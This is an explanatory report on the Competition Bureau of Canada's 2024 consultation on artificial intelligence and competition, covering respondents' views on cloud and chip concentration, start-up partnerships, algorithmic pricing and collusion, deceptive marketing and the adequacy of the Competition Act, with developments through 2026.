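# The Competition Bureau of Canada's 2024 consultation on AI and competition

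## What the Bureau asked in 2024, and who answered

In March 2024 the Competition Bureau, which enforces Canada's competition law, published a discussion paper on artificial intelligence (AI) and asked the public to respond. It received 28 submissions from companies, associations, advocacy groups and individuals, and summarised them in January 2025 in a report, *Consultation on Artificial Intelligence and Competition: What We Heard*. The consultation had no legal force, but a Bureau spokesperson said the submissions would inform the agency's later work (Hemmadi, 2024, *Tech giants say they’re a boon to AI development*, in the Canadian business news site The Logic).

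### The Bureau and the Competition Act

The Bureau is an independent law enforcement agency of the federal government, headed by the Commissioner of Competition. In *Artificial Intelligence and Competitive Dynamics in Downstream Markets* (2025), a note to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, the Bureau explained that its task is to keep Canadian markets competitive for the benefit of consumers and businesses. It investigates and brings cases but does not judge them. The Competition Tribunal, a specialised body, hears most civil cases, and federal prosecutors take criminal ones to court.

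Four parts of the Competition Act matter for AI. The merger provisions let the Bureau challenge a deal that is likely to lessen or prevent competition substantially. The abuse of dominance provisions apply to a firm that uses market power, meaning the ability to influence the price of what it sells, to exclude or punish rivals. Being large is not illegal in itself. The cartel provisions make it a crime for competitors to agree to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict supply. The requirement of an agreement matters because two pricing programs might keep prices high without any agreement between their owners. The Act also forbids deceptive marketing, which could include exaggerating what an AI product does or using a cloned voice to make a dishonest sales call.

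Besides enforcing the Act, the Bureau advises governments on policy and carries out market studies, which examine how competition works in an industry and don't require a suspected offence. Recent amendments let it ask the Federal Court to order companies to provide information for these studies, as the law firm Baker McKenzie noted in *Competition Bureau releases report from public consultation about effects of AI* (2025).

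Parliament was amending the Competition Act while the consultation ran. Bill C-56, adopted in December 2023, had added excessive and unfair selling prices to the list of anti-competitive acts, and Bill C-59 followed in June 2024. According to the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), the two bills together also opened some agreements between non-competitors to civil review, gave private parties wider access to the Tribunal and sharply raised penalties.

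Because of this timing, two submissions that called existing law sufficient were describing slightly different versions of it. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, or CCIA (2024), cited the Act as last amended in December 2023. The Canadian Chamber of Commerce, in *Consultation on artificial intelligence and competition* (2024), wrote on 28 June of powers that Parliament had added "only last week".

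### The discussion paper

The Competition Bureau published its discussion paper, *Artificial intelligence and competition*, on 20 March 2024. Its three parts cover what AI is, which markets produce it, and how it may affect competition. The Bureau found no agreed definition of AI. It quoted the one in the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a bill then before Parliament, and listed eight families of technology, from machine learning to robotics. The bill died in January 2025, as Baker McKenzie pointed out, which left competition law without a settled definition of AI.

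The Bureau divided AI markets into three layers, often called the AI stack. It illustrated the layers with a chatbot and a self-driving car.

| Layer | What firms supply | Chatbot | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Compute (processing power, chips, cloud services) and data | Text, and compute suited to the model | Images, video and audio, and compute suited to the model |
| Development | Models, algorithms and architectures | Large language models and other machine learning | Computer vision, and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) |
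| Deployment | Products for customers | The released chatbot | The released car |

The bottom layer has the fewest suppliers. Few firms design or manufacture the chips that AI developers use most. Data centres are expensive, so a developer without one will probably rent compute from a cloud provider, and the main providers are a few large technology firms. The Bureau saw a more mixed middle layer of large companies, start-ups and academic groups, some of which publish their models' code while others keep it closed. Firms in the top layer either build their own models or buy access to someone else's.

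Language models and self-driving cars need different data, so an obstacle in one market may not exist in the other. Developers of language models used mostly public text in 2024, although the Bureau cited research suggesting that this supply could run out within a few years. A new self-driving car company presumably has more trouble getting data from the start, because it needs footage of roads.

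#### Vertical integration

Vertical integration means that one firm operates at several layers of the stack, as Amazon, Google and Microsoft do. A start-up that trains its model on Google's cloud is buying an essential input from a company that also sells models. The Bureau was concerned that such a supplier might use its position against its customers.

The discussion paper describes two ways a supplier can use its control of an input against customers it competes with. It can refuse to deal with them, or it can narrow the gap between what it charges for the input and what they can charge for the finished product, which competition lawyers call a margin squeeze. Suppose a start-up sells a service for $100 and pays a cloud provider $60 for the compute behind it. The provider then raises the price of compute to $80 and launches a competing service at $90. If the start-up matches that price,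 it has $10 left for staff, research and profit, down from $40.

Firms can also integrate through a merger, which may suddenly turn another firm's supplier into its competitor. The Bureau wrote that any merger involving a supplier of AI chips or cloud services could warrant additional scrutiny, because those markets were already highly concentrated.

#### Barriers to entry

A barrier to entry is anything that makes it hard for a new firm to enter a market. Compute was the clearest example in the paper. Its upfront costs are high, it has few suppliers, and graphics processing units, the chips most developers used for training, were in short supply in early 2024.

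The Bureau was less sure about data. Most of the data used to develop recent well-known models was public, which suggests that entrants could get it too. But proprietary data already mattered at certain stages of development, and large technology firms hold a lot of it from their other businesses. Synthetic data, which software generates, might fill the gap cheaply, but it risks "model collapse", in which errors and biases in the generated data degrade models trained on it.

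A firm's size can become a barrier to its rivals. A large firm spreads the fixed cost of developing a model over more sales, so its cost per sale is lower (economies of scale). The Bureau also described a data network effect, in which a popular product collects more data from its users, which improves the product and attracts more users. A rival that starts later then finds it hard to catch up.

The remaining pages on harm cover price cuts aimed only at customers who might leave, pricing software that could help competitors coordinate, and AI-generated content in deceptive marketing.

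#### A neutral paper, mostly

The Bureau wrote that the paper was "not meant to predict any outcomes or provide any recommendations". It kept to this when discussing harms, qualifying nearly every claim with "could" or "may". But its statements on policy are hard to read as anything other than recommendations. It wrote that AI policies should be technology-neutral, meaning that they should apply whatever technology a business uses, and that governments should harmonise them across borders and review them regularly.

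Some of the discussion paper's points reappeared in the responses. The Canadian Marketing Association, in its *Submission to the Competition Bureau* (2024), began its remarks on policy by agreeing that rules should be technology-neutral. The Canadian Chamber of Commerce objected to AI-specific rules, arguing that they would bring "regulatory overhead that smaller competitors struggle to support", which nearly repeats a sentence from the discussion paper. Where respondents agree on such points, it may be partly because they had all just read the same document.

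#### The questions

The Bureau asked eight questions in the paper. It first asked whether its list of technologies had left any out, and whether any technologies were particularly significant in Canada. It then asked whether its three-layer description matched what people saw in Canadian markets, and whether Canadian firms faced particular issues in getting compute, data or models. The last four questions were what other factors affect competition in AI, what other aspects of the sector are relevant to the factors already listed, which of the possible problems were particularly significant in Canada, and what a market study might usefully examine.

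Half of the questions are specifically about Canada. The Bureau did not ask whether the Competition Act needs to change, so the many views on that subject came from respondents who chose to raise it. It also did not ask for figures on prices, contracts or market shares. It wanted opinions and leads, so a submission could answer every question in full without containing any new evidence.

### The timetable

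In its launch announcement, the Competition Bureau (2024) said it wanted to understand how competition was developing in AI markets, how it could protect and promote that competition, and how it could prepare for harm. It invited feedback from those who do business in AI markets and those with expertise in or experience of the technology, who could also raise other issues.

The Bureau first set a deadline of 4 May 2024, the date given in Baker McKenzie's client alert of 30 April, *Competition Bureau seeks comments on the effects of artificial intelligence on competition* (2024). It then extended the deadline to 7 July. NetChoice's *Comments on Artificial Intelligence and Competition Discussion Paper* (2024) is dated 29 April, but the Chamber and the Canadian Marketing Association used the extension and filed in June.

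The Bureau promised to post each submission on its website in its original language, unless the respondent asked for confidentiality. Anyone can therefore check much, but perhaps not all, of the January 2025 summary against the submissions.

### The respondents

The Competition Bureau (2025) described the 28 respondents as domestic and international, and listed individuals, consumer advocacy groups, think tanks, academics, members of the legal community, industry associations and large technology companies. Baker McKenzie adds that the lawyers included class action firms. Neither says how many respondents were of each type.

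Twelve of the 28 respondents can be identified by name from their own publications or from press and law firm accounts. The other sixteen include all of the academics, individuals and class action firms.

Four of the twelve are American technology companies. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell cloud computing and have partnerships with start-ups that develop AI models. Salesforce sells business software and, unlike the other three, warned the Bureau about the effects of those partnerships.

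Another four are business associations. The Canadian Chamber of Commerce is the country's largest, with a network representing nearly 200,000 businesses. The Canadian Marketing Association represents marketers in companies, charities and public bodies. NetChoice is an American association of e-commerce and online companies. CCIA is an international trade association of technology and communications firms, with its office in Washington. It attached a study of generative AI that it had commissioned from the consultancy Copenhagen Economics, dated February 2024, a month before the Bureau published its questions.

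Two think tanks took opposite sides. The Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power, wanted the Bureau to examine whether AI partnerships were in effect mergers. The Center for Data Innovation, a US-based group that studies data and technology policy, saw no clear evidence of a problem that would justify intervention (Omaar, 2024, *Comments to the Competition Bureau Canada on Artificial Intelligence and Competition*).

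The last two are the American Bar Association, the main professional body for lawyers in the United States, and Option consommateurs, a Quebec consumer group that gives legal and budgeting advice and brings class actions. Option consommateurs filed *L'intelligence artificielle et la concurrence* (2024) in French and organised its comments by the Act's categories, starting with deceptive marketing.

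By this count, eight of the twelve are companies or business associations, and eight have their head offices in the United States. These proportions may not hold for all 28. Organisations that publish their submissions, or that journalists name, are more likely to be large, and the other sixteen may well include a larger share of consumers, scholars and people writing for themselves.

The respondents were self-selected, with an interest in the subject and the time to write about it. A company could also be heard twice if it filed under its own name and belonged to an association that filed. The 28 submissions therefore show the range of arguments reasonably well, because the people with most at stake had every reason to put their best case, but they are a poor guide to how common each view is. Baker McKenzie reports that over a third of the submissions raised concerns about AI and deceptive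 marketing, which could be as few as ten. For comparison, the Bureau's later consultation on algorithmic pricing drew more than 100 submissions, according to the broadcaster CJME.

Respondents' concessions against their own interest probably deserve more weight than the number of respondents on each side. The Canadian Chamber of Commerce argued that competition was strong but acknowledged that computing power did "seem to be relatively concentrated". The Canadian Marketing Association defended pricing algorithms but accepted that they could encourage opportunistic behaviour in markets with little competition.

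The most awkward gap is the lack of published submissions from notable Canadian AI companies. Hemmadi found none in August 2024, though one or more may have filed in confidence. The Chamber consulted its members before writing, but the sectors it named were telecommunications, cyber security, finance, insurance, manufacturing and the creative industries, not AI development.

Cohere, a Toronto company that builds large language models, appears in the submissions only as an example in other people's arguments. Amazon, Google and Microsoft each cited it as a leading competitor in the market for models. Cohere rents its computing power from Google, and Salesforce is one of its investors. Few companies were better placed to answer the Bureau's question about how Canadian firms get access to compute, but the published answers came from Google, Salesforce and Cohere's rivals.

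## Submissions on market power, cloud services and partnerships

Much of the consultation was about relationships like the one between Cohere and Google, which both supplies Cohere and competes with it. Respondents disagreed about whether companies that control compute, chips and data can shut out their rivals, and whether those companies' investments in start-ups make this more or less likely.

The Competition Bureau described the views it received as mixed. Some respondents thought large firms held so many of the necessary resources that competitors would struggle to enter the market. Others thought competitors could enter by using, for example, synthetic data or open-source models, whose code anyone can use and change for free.

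### When squeezing a rival pays

Suppose a start-up charges $100 a month for a chatbot. For each customer, it pays a cloud owner $60 for compute and spends $30 on staff and research, which leaves a profit of $10. The cloud owner sells a similar chatbot, also for $100. If the cloud owner raises the price of compute to $70, the start-up makes no profit, and if the price goes any higher, it loses money on every customer.

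Whether the cloud owner gains is less clear. Suppose it spends $40 per customer to supply the compute. At the old price, it earned $20 on each of the start-up's customers. If the start-up closes and a customer moves to the cloud owner's chatbot, the owner earns $30, assuming it also spends $30 on staff and research. So it gains only if more than two-thirds of the start-up's customers choose its chatbot. And if another provider will supply the same compute for $60, the start-up can switch to that provider.

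The dispute therefore depends a good deal on how easily a start-up can change its cloud provider and where the start-up's customers would go if it closed. None of the respondents discussed below gave figures for either.

### The case that competition is strong

Amazon told the Bureau that "there is intense competition at all levels", as Hemmadi reported. Google cited the rate at which people were founding AI companies and its own research paper on the transformer, the design behind large language models. The paper is good evidence that an incumbent gave away an important idea, but a start-up still needs chips to use that idea on a large scale.

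The Canadian Chamber of Commerce cited a 2022 report that counted 1,696 AI start-ups in Canada, and reasonably assumed that there were more by 2024. But the number of start-ups is weak evidence of who controls computing power. The Chamber mentioned financial technology, clean technology and life sciences, where start-ups are more likely to buy computing power than to sell it. Many such start-ups could compete with one another even if a single company supplied their computing power.

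NetChoice also relied on numbers, citing thousands of AI developers worldwide, and argued that technology leaders don't last. It said newcomers such as OpenAI and DeepMind had often surpassed IBM and Microsoft. These examples are odd because Google had owned DeepMind since 2014 and Microsoft had pledged billions of dollars to OpenAI. NetChoice also cited an article about Alpaca, a chatbot that cost less than $600 to make, as evidence that open-source technology had made entry cheap. Researchers at Stanford University made Alpaca by adjusting a model that Meta had already trained, so the $600 excludes the larger cost of training that model.

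The Chamber's better argument was that there is "only an ambiguous relationship between concentration and competition", which is standard economics. Three large suppliers may compete hard for every customer, and a firm may be large because it is good. The Bureau therefore could not infer either harm or healthy competition from market shares alone, yet the Chamber headed this part of its letter with the claim that competition "is strong across the AI ecosystem".

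#### Data

Respondents who doubted that barriers were high made their strongest arguments about data. The Chamber argued that developers could use public or synthetic data, and that the most effective model might turn out to be smaller and more efficient. Baker McKenzie notes a related argument in the Bureau's summary, that many AI "unicorns" (start-ups worth more than $1 billion) had not relied on data from large firms.

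In a joint submission, the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) and the Macdonald-Laurier Institute, an Ottawa think tank, made the fullest case that data has diminishing returns, so that having the most matters much less than having enough. They argued that OpenAI produced the first big success even though Meta arguably held the world's largest collection of real chats and Google had been working on AI for years. They put ChatGPT's market share at about 60%, but warned that reliable numbers were hard to find.

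They also objected to the idea of data as a barrier. Companies use data to improve their products or lower their prices, they argued, so calling data a barrier comes close to calling competition a barrier.

I find no comparable argument about compute in their submission.

OpenAI may have had less data than Google, but it could use Microsoft's cloud. The two think tanks also acknowledged that the incumbents' existing services could become an advantage once companies had to make money from AI.

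#### Access to inputs

CCIA saw "no immediate signs of a lack of access to inputs", although the Bureau had just described a shortage of graphics processing units. CCIA expected better chips to lower the cost of computing, and argued that fine-tuning (adapting an existing model with a little extra training) was bringing competitors to market faster. Fine-tuning does let small firms build useful products cheaply, but they depend on the original model's owner continuing to release or sell it.

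The Center for Data Innovation was more cautious, with Omaar seeing no clear evidence at that stage that the market was failing, that newcomers faced high barriers or that large firms were excluding rivals. That may well have been true in 2024, but the Bureau had not asked anyone for contracts or prices, where such evidence would probably be. Although a lack of evidence is a good reason not to bring a case, it is a weak argument against studying the market.

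NetChoice accepted that abuse-of-dominance law would cover an incumbent that refused to supply rivals with essential data or compute, but it doubted that the Bureau needed new rules for such refusals.

### Salesforce on critical inputs

Salesforce (2024) gave the most detailed account of how exclusion might work. It saw a significant risk that a few dominant companies would "lock up critical inputs either directly or through partnerships", and listed six practices for regulators to watch. One concerns interoperability (products from different suppliers working together) and data portability (customers being able to take their data elsewhere).

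| What a cloud owner might do | Harm that Salesforce feared |
|---|---|
| Require a model to run only on its cloud | Customers must use that cloud to get the model |
| Arrange for rivals to get a model late, or in a worse version | Rivals delay their products or release weaker ones |
| Keep parts of its infrastructure for its own AI products | Rivals' products cannot compete on equal terms |
| Tie up training data or chips | Rivals cannot train or run models |
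| Limit interoperability or data portability | Customers cannot easily leave |
| Learn about rivals through a partnership with a model developer | The cloud owner sees rivals' prompts, usage or product plans |

Salesforce wrote the most about exclusive agreements between model developers and cloud providers. If a business must keep its data in certain countries and the developer cannot offer that itself, the business has to buy the model from the developer's cloud partner, which can set the terms. Exclusivity might also lead the developer to design its models around the partner's products, and other cloud providers would have one less model to offer.

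Salesforce described plausible problems to look for, but it named no contract or incident. It also told the Bureau that its customers would be able to choose among models from Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, so nobody seems to have locked it out by May 2024.

Salesforce also had commercial interests of its own. Its US$500 million AI fund had invested in Anthropic, Cohere and the French developer Mistral. It also owns Slack, a workplace messaging service, and it complained about companies that combine cloud infrastructure with office and communication software. It didn't name Microsoft, but the description fits Microsoft, whose Teams service competes with Slack.

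In 2026 the British competition authority, the CMA, took up a similar concern when it began investigating Microsoft's business software, including how easily AI assistants can work with it. Google told the investigation that Microsoft was "effectively a gatekeeper" and steered captive users towards its own cloud and AI products. Google competes with Microsoft and so has an interest in saying this, but its account is much closer to what Salesforce told the Bureau than to Google's own submission, which described a flourishing market.

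### Partnerships or "acquisitions by stealth"

By August 2024 Amazon had committed US$4 billion to Anthropic, which used Amazon's cloud and had also received money from Google. OpenAI, Microsoft's partner, used Microsoft's cloud. The Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project told the Bureau that such deals might be "acquisitions by stealth". Hemmadi reported its argument that a large firm can gain "a high degree of indirect control" over a start-up by investing in it. The group wanted the Bureau to examine whether the deals were really mergers.

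Microsoft replied that partnerships give both sides something they need. The start-up gets money, sometimes compute, and the credibility of a famous investor. The large firm gets to build on innovation at a start-up's speed, along with what Microsoft called "strategic optionality". Microsoft added that large technology companies were then choosing to partner with start-ups rather than buy them.

"Strategic optionality" is a poor phrase for the defence to use, because an option is valuable for what its owner can do later, and the Anti-Monopoly Project was worried about what a large partner might do later. Reuters' *Microsoft singles out Google's competitive edge in generative AI* (2024) reports that Microsoft had told European regulators a few months earlier that only Google was strong and independent at every layer, from chips to an app store, and that "everyone else must rely on partnerships".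 If so, partnerships are essential to competition with Google, but it would also mean that a start-up can't easily enter on its own, as the critics had been saying.

The International Center for Law & Economics and the Macdonald-Laurier Institute disputed the claim that large technology companies gain hidden control of AI developers through partnerships. Amazon's $4 billion investment in Anthropic, valued at $18.4 billion, would give it a stake of about 22%, reportedly with no board seats or special voting rights. Microsoft had reportedly invested $16 million in Mistral, less than 1% of Mistral's value. Microsoft had also hired two of Inflection AI's three founders and paid $620 million for non-exclusive rights to sell access to the company's model. The think tanks knew of no exclusivity agreements in any of these deals.

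Their figures make an outright takeover implausible in these cases. But their comparison omits Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, the one that regulators in the United States, Britain and the European Union were all investigating. They also measured control mainly by shares and votes. An investor may have leverage, regardless of its voting rights, over a start-up that trains its models on the investor's servers, particularly if moving to another cloud would take months. The contracts that would show the extent of this leverage were not public.

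### Remedies and "AI democratization"

Respondents proposed three main ways to lower barriers to entry: protecting access to training data, encouraging more varied public and private investment, and promoting fair partnerships between large and small firms. Baker McKenzie adds that the investment would include public support for compute. Many respondents also urged the Bureau to do more research, including research on the effects of partnerships and acquisitions.

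These proposals are mild. Protecting access to data addresses the input that was probably the least scarce. Public investment could help with compute, but the respondents who thought competition was healthy disagreed about it. The Chamber expected the 2024 federal budget to improve access enough to make concern premature. ICLE and the Macdonald-Laurier Institute thought the $2.4 billion in that budget should go to applications, education and adoption instead of computing power. The Bureau's summary does not define fair partnerships.

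The Bureau also reported support for "AI democratization", or making AI accessible to more people and to smaller firms. Respondents suggested lowering barriers around intellectual property and data, and supporting automation that helps a wider range of businesses work efficiently. For example, a small accounting firm that can afford a good AI assistant may take clients from a large one, and its customers benefit.

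But this kind of democratization increases competition in accounting, not in AI. The small firm and the large one may both pay the same cloud provider, which gains business as more firms join them. Control of AI can therefore become more concentrated while cheap access to it spreads.

### The arguments in 2026

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. The Associated Press (November 2026) reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* that the base offering was about $81 billion and that the company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day. This is the best evidence so far for Microsoft's side of the argument, because a start-up that took money from two cloud owners became one of the world's most valuable companies under its own name. One would not expect that if the investments had been an acquisition by stealth.

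Anthropic's success is weaker evidence that barriers to entry are low, because the company grew using Amazon's money and servers. It suggests that a start-up can catch up with the incumbents if some of them fund it. A company without such a backer might not have caught up.

The incumbents' spending has meanwhile risen sharply. Fortune (October 2026), in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*, put Amazon's planned capital spending for 2026 at about $220 billion, Alphabet's at up to $205 billion and Microsoft's at about $170 billion. The largest public offering on record raised little more than a third of what Amazon alone planned to spend in a year. This supports those who said compute was a barrier. But companies that expected little competition would be unlikely to spend so much, and the new data centres could eventually make compute cheaper for everyone.

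CCIA has since argued that more efficient training methods let smaller companies compete with the leaders. These methods may well make it cheaper to match last year's best model, but the leaders' budgets suggest that building a state-of-the-art model still takes a great deal of hardware.

#### The C.D. Howe commentary

In *Chipping In*, a commentary for the Canadian think tank C.D. Howe Institute, Schwanen (2026) accepted that large firms held significant positions in infrastructure but judged competition to be dynamic. Oracle, founded in the 1970s as a software company, had become a major supplier of AI infrastructure, and Cohere was securing chips from CoreWeave, a specialised data centre company. Alternative suppliers like these make it much harder for a large firm to exploit a start-up.

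Some of Schwanen's other figures are less reassuring about competition. In 2024, Nvidia held almost 90% of the market for AI accelerators, the chips that train and run models. Prices for renting data centre capacity in North America had risen by about 67% in four years. The research group Epoch AI keeps a database of more than 3,200 AI models, but just over 40 of those released since the end of 2020 were at the frontier, and most of these came from companies with very substantial backing. As with the Chamber's start-ups, the total count and the frontier count describe different markets.

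Schwanen recommended a light-touch approach to partnerships, noting that authorities in the United States, Britain and Germany had looked into them and decided not to act. Those decisions are only modest support, since an authority may drop a case for legal or political reasons, and the American authority had changed leadership. OpenAI's growing list of partners besides Microsoft is better evidence, because it suggests that a start-up can become less dependent on one partner. Schwanen recommended that authorities concerned about a partnership look for terms that stop the smaller partner from leaving.

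He opposed breaking up large firms but would let the Bureau seek shared access where one company controls a "chokepoint" that innovators need. He also suggested regularly surveying smaller innovators about their arrangements with large firms. These surveys could supply some of the evidence the 2024 consultation lacked, especially if companies like Cohere could answer in confidence.

His advice that the Bureau hold back where government policy already widens access is harder to accept. Canada's public computing strategy began with $2 billion, which is tiny compared with what the cloud owners spend.

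#### The 2026 cloud report

The Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project returned to the subject in June 2026 with a report on cloud computing, *Parting Clouds*. The group found that Amazon, Microsoft and Google held 85% of Canada's public cloud market, compared with 66% worldwide, according to Global News (2026). It also warned about "maplewashed dependencies", meaning Canadian alternatives that would still leave customers dependent (CBC News, *Canada's cloud market is 'broken,' report warns*, 2026).

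The think tank's main proposed remedy was for the federal government to require interoperability when buying cloud services and when funding domestic ones (Singh, 2026, *Think tank urges cloud competition reforms, interoperability requirements*). Salesforce had raised the same problem two years earlier, but interoperability was not among the main remedies in the Bureau's summary.

The 85% figure is the combined share of three competing companies, and it covers public cloud services in general, not just the compute that AI developers use. The Chamber's point about concentration applies to this figure as much as it did in 2024. But the proposed remedy doesn't depend on the exact share. If the start-up with the $100 chatbot could move to another cloud in a week, its current provider would gain little by raising the price to $70. Interoperability would help less with chips, because a start-up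 that changes clouds will probably still use Nvidia's.

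## Submissions on pricing, deceptive marketing and the law

Algorithmic pricing, the use of software to set or recommend prices, was one of the most common themes in the submissions. Respondents who worried about it feared that rivals would stop competing with each other, whereas the fear about cloud services was that large firms would drive out their rivals. The Competition Bureau later counted more than 60 companies in Canada that offer algorithmic pricing services.

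### How software could keep prices high

Suppose two online shops sell the same phone charger, which costs each of them $10. Each day, a hundred people buy one from the cheaper shop, or split evenly between the two if the prices match. To keep the sums simple, each shop charges either $30 or $40.

| Prices | Shop A's daily profit | Shop B's daily profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge $30 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
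| Both charge $40 | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| A charges $30, B charges $40 | $2,000 | $0 |

Both shops would earn more if they both charged $40 than if they both charged $30. But either one can gain $500 a day by dropping to $30 while the other stays at $40, so competition should normally bring both prices down. The price stays at $40 only if each shop expects the other to respond quickly to a cut. If a rival checks prices by hand once a week, a shop that cuts its price earns an extra $3,500 before the rival responds. If the rival's software responds within an hour, the shop earns only about $21 extra, then loses about the same amount every hour that both prices stay at $30.

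Software could keep the price at $40 by carrying out a cartel agreement, by linking the shops through a common supplier, or by learning to collude on its own. In a cartel, the shop owners agree on $40 and use software to apply the price, watch for cheating and punish it. Section 45 of the Competition Act makes such an agreement between competitors a crime, whether or not they use software to enforce it.

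In a hub-and-spoke arrangement, both shops (the spokes) take advice from the same supplier of pricing software (the hub), which recommends $40 to each. Whether this breaks section 45 depends on what the shops have agreed. If each signs up on the understanding that the other will also follow the recommendations, a prosecutor could argue that they have an agreement with each other. If each buys the software only because it seems useful, its only agreement is with the supplier, which isn't a competitor because it doesn't sell chargers.

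Programs might also arrive at $40 without a common supplier. Each shop buys its own program and sets it to maximise profit. The programs test different prices, and both settle at $40 because every cut to $30 brings a quick response. This is tacit collusion, in which rivals keep prices high by responding to one another without an agreement, so section 45 doesn't apply. The owners may not know why their profits have risen, but their customers still pay an extra $1,000 a day in total, as they would to a cartel.

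### Efficiency gains and personal prices

According to Baker McKenzie, the American Bar Association argued that algorithmic pricing might improve competition by letting companies keep a consistent approach while "rapidly adjusting to market shifts". For example, a shop with too many chargers can cut its price the same afternoon. But fast reactions also make a price cut pointless for the two shops above. The effect on buyers depends largely on what the software reacts to. They benefit when prices follow stock and demand, but an instant response to a rival's price may discourage the rival from cutting it.

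The Canadian Marketing Association (2024) wrote that economists generally agree that algorithms can make markets more efficient when they respond to demand and costs. The association didn't mention rivals' prices, which CCIA listed among the things pricing algorithms analyse.

The marketers also separated older, rule-based systems, which they said are not AI, from machine learning and generative models. They thought the newer systems could bring the same benefits but were more likely to leave consumers worse off if companies managed data and AI carelessly. The distinction is useful because only a learning system could arrive at a collusive strategy that nobody had programmed. But a rule-based system could also discourage price cuts. If a shop set a simple program to charge $40 and match any lower price within the hour, its rival would gain almost nothing from a cut. Careful data management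 would not necessarily stop a learning system from colluding either, since it could do so with accurate, lawfully obtained data.

CCIA said that personalised pricing can bring consumers targeted discounts. Option consommateurs feared that companies would use personal data to charge each customer close to the most that customer would pay. Both can happen at once. If one customer would pay $45 for a charger and another only $25, a shop that can tell them apart may charge them $44 and $24 instead of charging everyone $30. The second customer can then buy a charger that was too expensive at $30, while the first pays $14 more. A competing shop can limit this by offering the first customer a lower price, but only if customers can compare prices, which Option consommateurs expected personalised pricing to make harder.

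Option consommateurs was also concerned about prices that rise with demand, citing an Uber ride that cost more than $400 during a New York snowstorm in 2013. It noted that nobody yet knew how the Act's new provision on excessive prices would apply.

### Evidence from real markets

CCIA told the Bureau that collusion through algorithms was a theoretical risk with no specific examples, and cited the Bureau's discussion paper. The paper made a narrower claim, that tacit collusion by AI had "not yet been observed or proven explicitly in real-world markets", and added that experiments showed it was possible. CCIA's claim was already too broad in 2024, because the US Justice Department had charged an online merchant in 2015 with using an algorithm to coordinate prices with other sellers, a case that Option consommateurs cited.

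Rental housing has since supplied a larger example. RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. On 24 November 2025, the U.S. Department of Justice (2025) filed a proposed settlement and wrote in a court filing that RealPage had amassed a "massive reservoir" of sensitive data from competing landlords. A settlement is not a court's finding that rents rose, but the risk is no longer only theoretical. RealPage's arrangement with landlords also looks much like the hub-and-spoke arrangement that many respondents feared.

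Two weeks earlier, the Competition Bureau (2025) had closed its own civil investigation into RealPage and another supplier, Yardi. It found that Canadian landlords had not used the software widely enough to harm competition substantially. The finding is only modest reassurance about the software itself, because landlords had significantly reduced their use of it since late 2024, after public concern and scrutiny. The Bureau said it remained concerned about how such tools might affect competition.

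CCIA's statement that there are no specific examples is now very hard to defend. But the rental cases don't show whether programs have learned to collude unaided, because they concern landlords who used common suppliers. That would be hard to prove. Two programs that independently charge $40 look much like two shops whose costs have gone up, and an investigator would need the shops' accounts and the programs' records to tell the difference. Option consommateurs similarly noted that the reasons for an algorithm's decisions often remain unknown. It added that some authorities, such as the Dutch financial markets regulator, use AI themselves to look for abuses.

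### Deceptive marketing

More than a third of the submissions raised deceptive marketing. Respondents were concerned about fake reviews, deepfakes (convincing fake audio, images or video), impersonation and phishing (tricking people into handing over money or personal details). Generative AI makes these existing practices cheaper and more convincing. They affect competition as well as the people they fool, because a shop with fake reviews can take customers from one that sells a better product.

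Option consommateurs gave as much attention to deception by ordinary businesses as to deception by criminals. A restaurant might use an AI-generated photograph that shows a larger meal than it serves, or a company might promise in its privacy policy to anonymise personal data without explaining that someone could still identify the customer. The group also discussed customer service chatbots. In 2024 a British Columbia tribunal ruled for a passenger after Air Canada's chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The ruling suggests that a company can be liable under existing law for what its chatbot tells customers, although the passenger brought the claim, not the Bureau.

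The business associations disagreed about the Bureau's role. The Canadian Marketing Association noted that the Act already prohibits deceptive practices, with or without AI, and wanted the Bureau to enforce it. The Canadian Chamber of Commerce doubted that the Bureau was best placed to deal with deepfakes, which might be a matter for other parts of government. Which body should act probably depends on who is behind the deception. A retailer's fake reviews are an ordinary case for the Bureau, but the police should handle a gang that clones a grandson's voice to ask for bail money.

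#### When to label AI-generated content

Respondents broadly agreed that labelling AI-generated content could reduce deception, but disagreed on when businesses should do it. Some wanted labels on any content that includes AI-generated material. Option consommateurs took this position on advertising and also wanted companies to disclose AI retouching. Others wanted labels only in certain cases, such as when the risk of deception is higher. The Canadian Marketing Association favoured telling consumers about AI where its use isn't obvious, without giving them too many disclaimers.

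If every use of AI needs a label, a retailer that removes a shadow from a product photograph has to display the same label as one that creates a video of a satisfied customer who doesn't exist, and shoppers may soon stop noticing it. If only risky uses need a label, the second retailer has to decide whether its own video is risky, and it has a strong incentive to decide that it isn't. A regulator could reduce this problem by listing the cases that always need a label, starting with invented people and altered product features.

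Neither Option consommateurs nor the Canadian Marketing Association offered evidence of how shoppers respond to labels. Labels would do little about fraud under either approach, because criminals who fake a bank manager's voice won't label their calls.

### Whether existing law is enough

The Chamber, NetChoice and CCIA all thought existing law was sufficient. The Chamber thought it was too early to know which of the Bureau's concerns would come true, and argued that applying the current Act predictably would give businesses clarity without hindering innovation. It also thought new rules were premature while Parliament was still considering the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, but that reason no longer applies because the bill lapsed in January 2025. It cited tying and bundling (selling products together), exclusive dealing and anti-competitive mergers as examples of conduct the law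 already covers. It didn't mention collusion, where other respondents had the most serious doubts about existing law.

NetChoice wanted the Bureau to put enforcement first. It argued that privacy, human rights and competition law already applied to AI, and that burdensome new rules could cede the technology to less democratic countries. It accepted that privacy and product liability law might need targeted updates, but suggested none for competition law. The Act's conspiracy provisions, it wrote, prohibit AI-enabled cartels "just as they do in any other context". CCIA similarly argued that collusion is illegal under section 45 whether or not firms use an algorithm.

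They are right about cartels. But outside cartels, tacit collusion is legal. Two petrol stations on the same corner may watch each other's signs and keep their prices high, as long as the owners make no agreement. This is presumably harder for people to keep up when there are many sellers or prices change often. If software makes it easier, a gap in the law that used to matter in a few markets could matter in many more.

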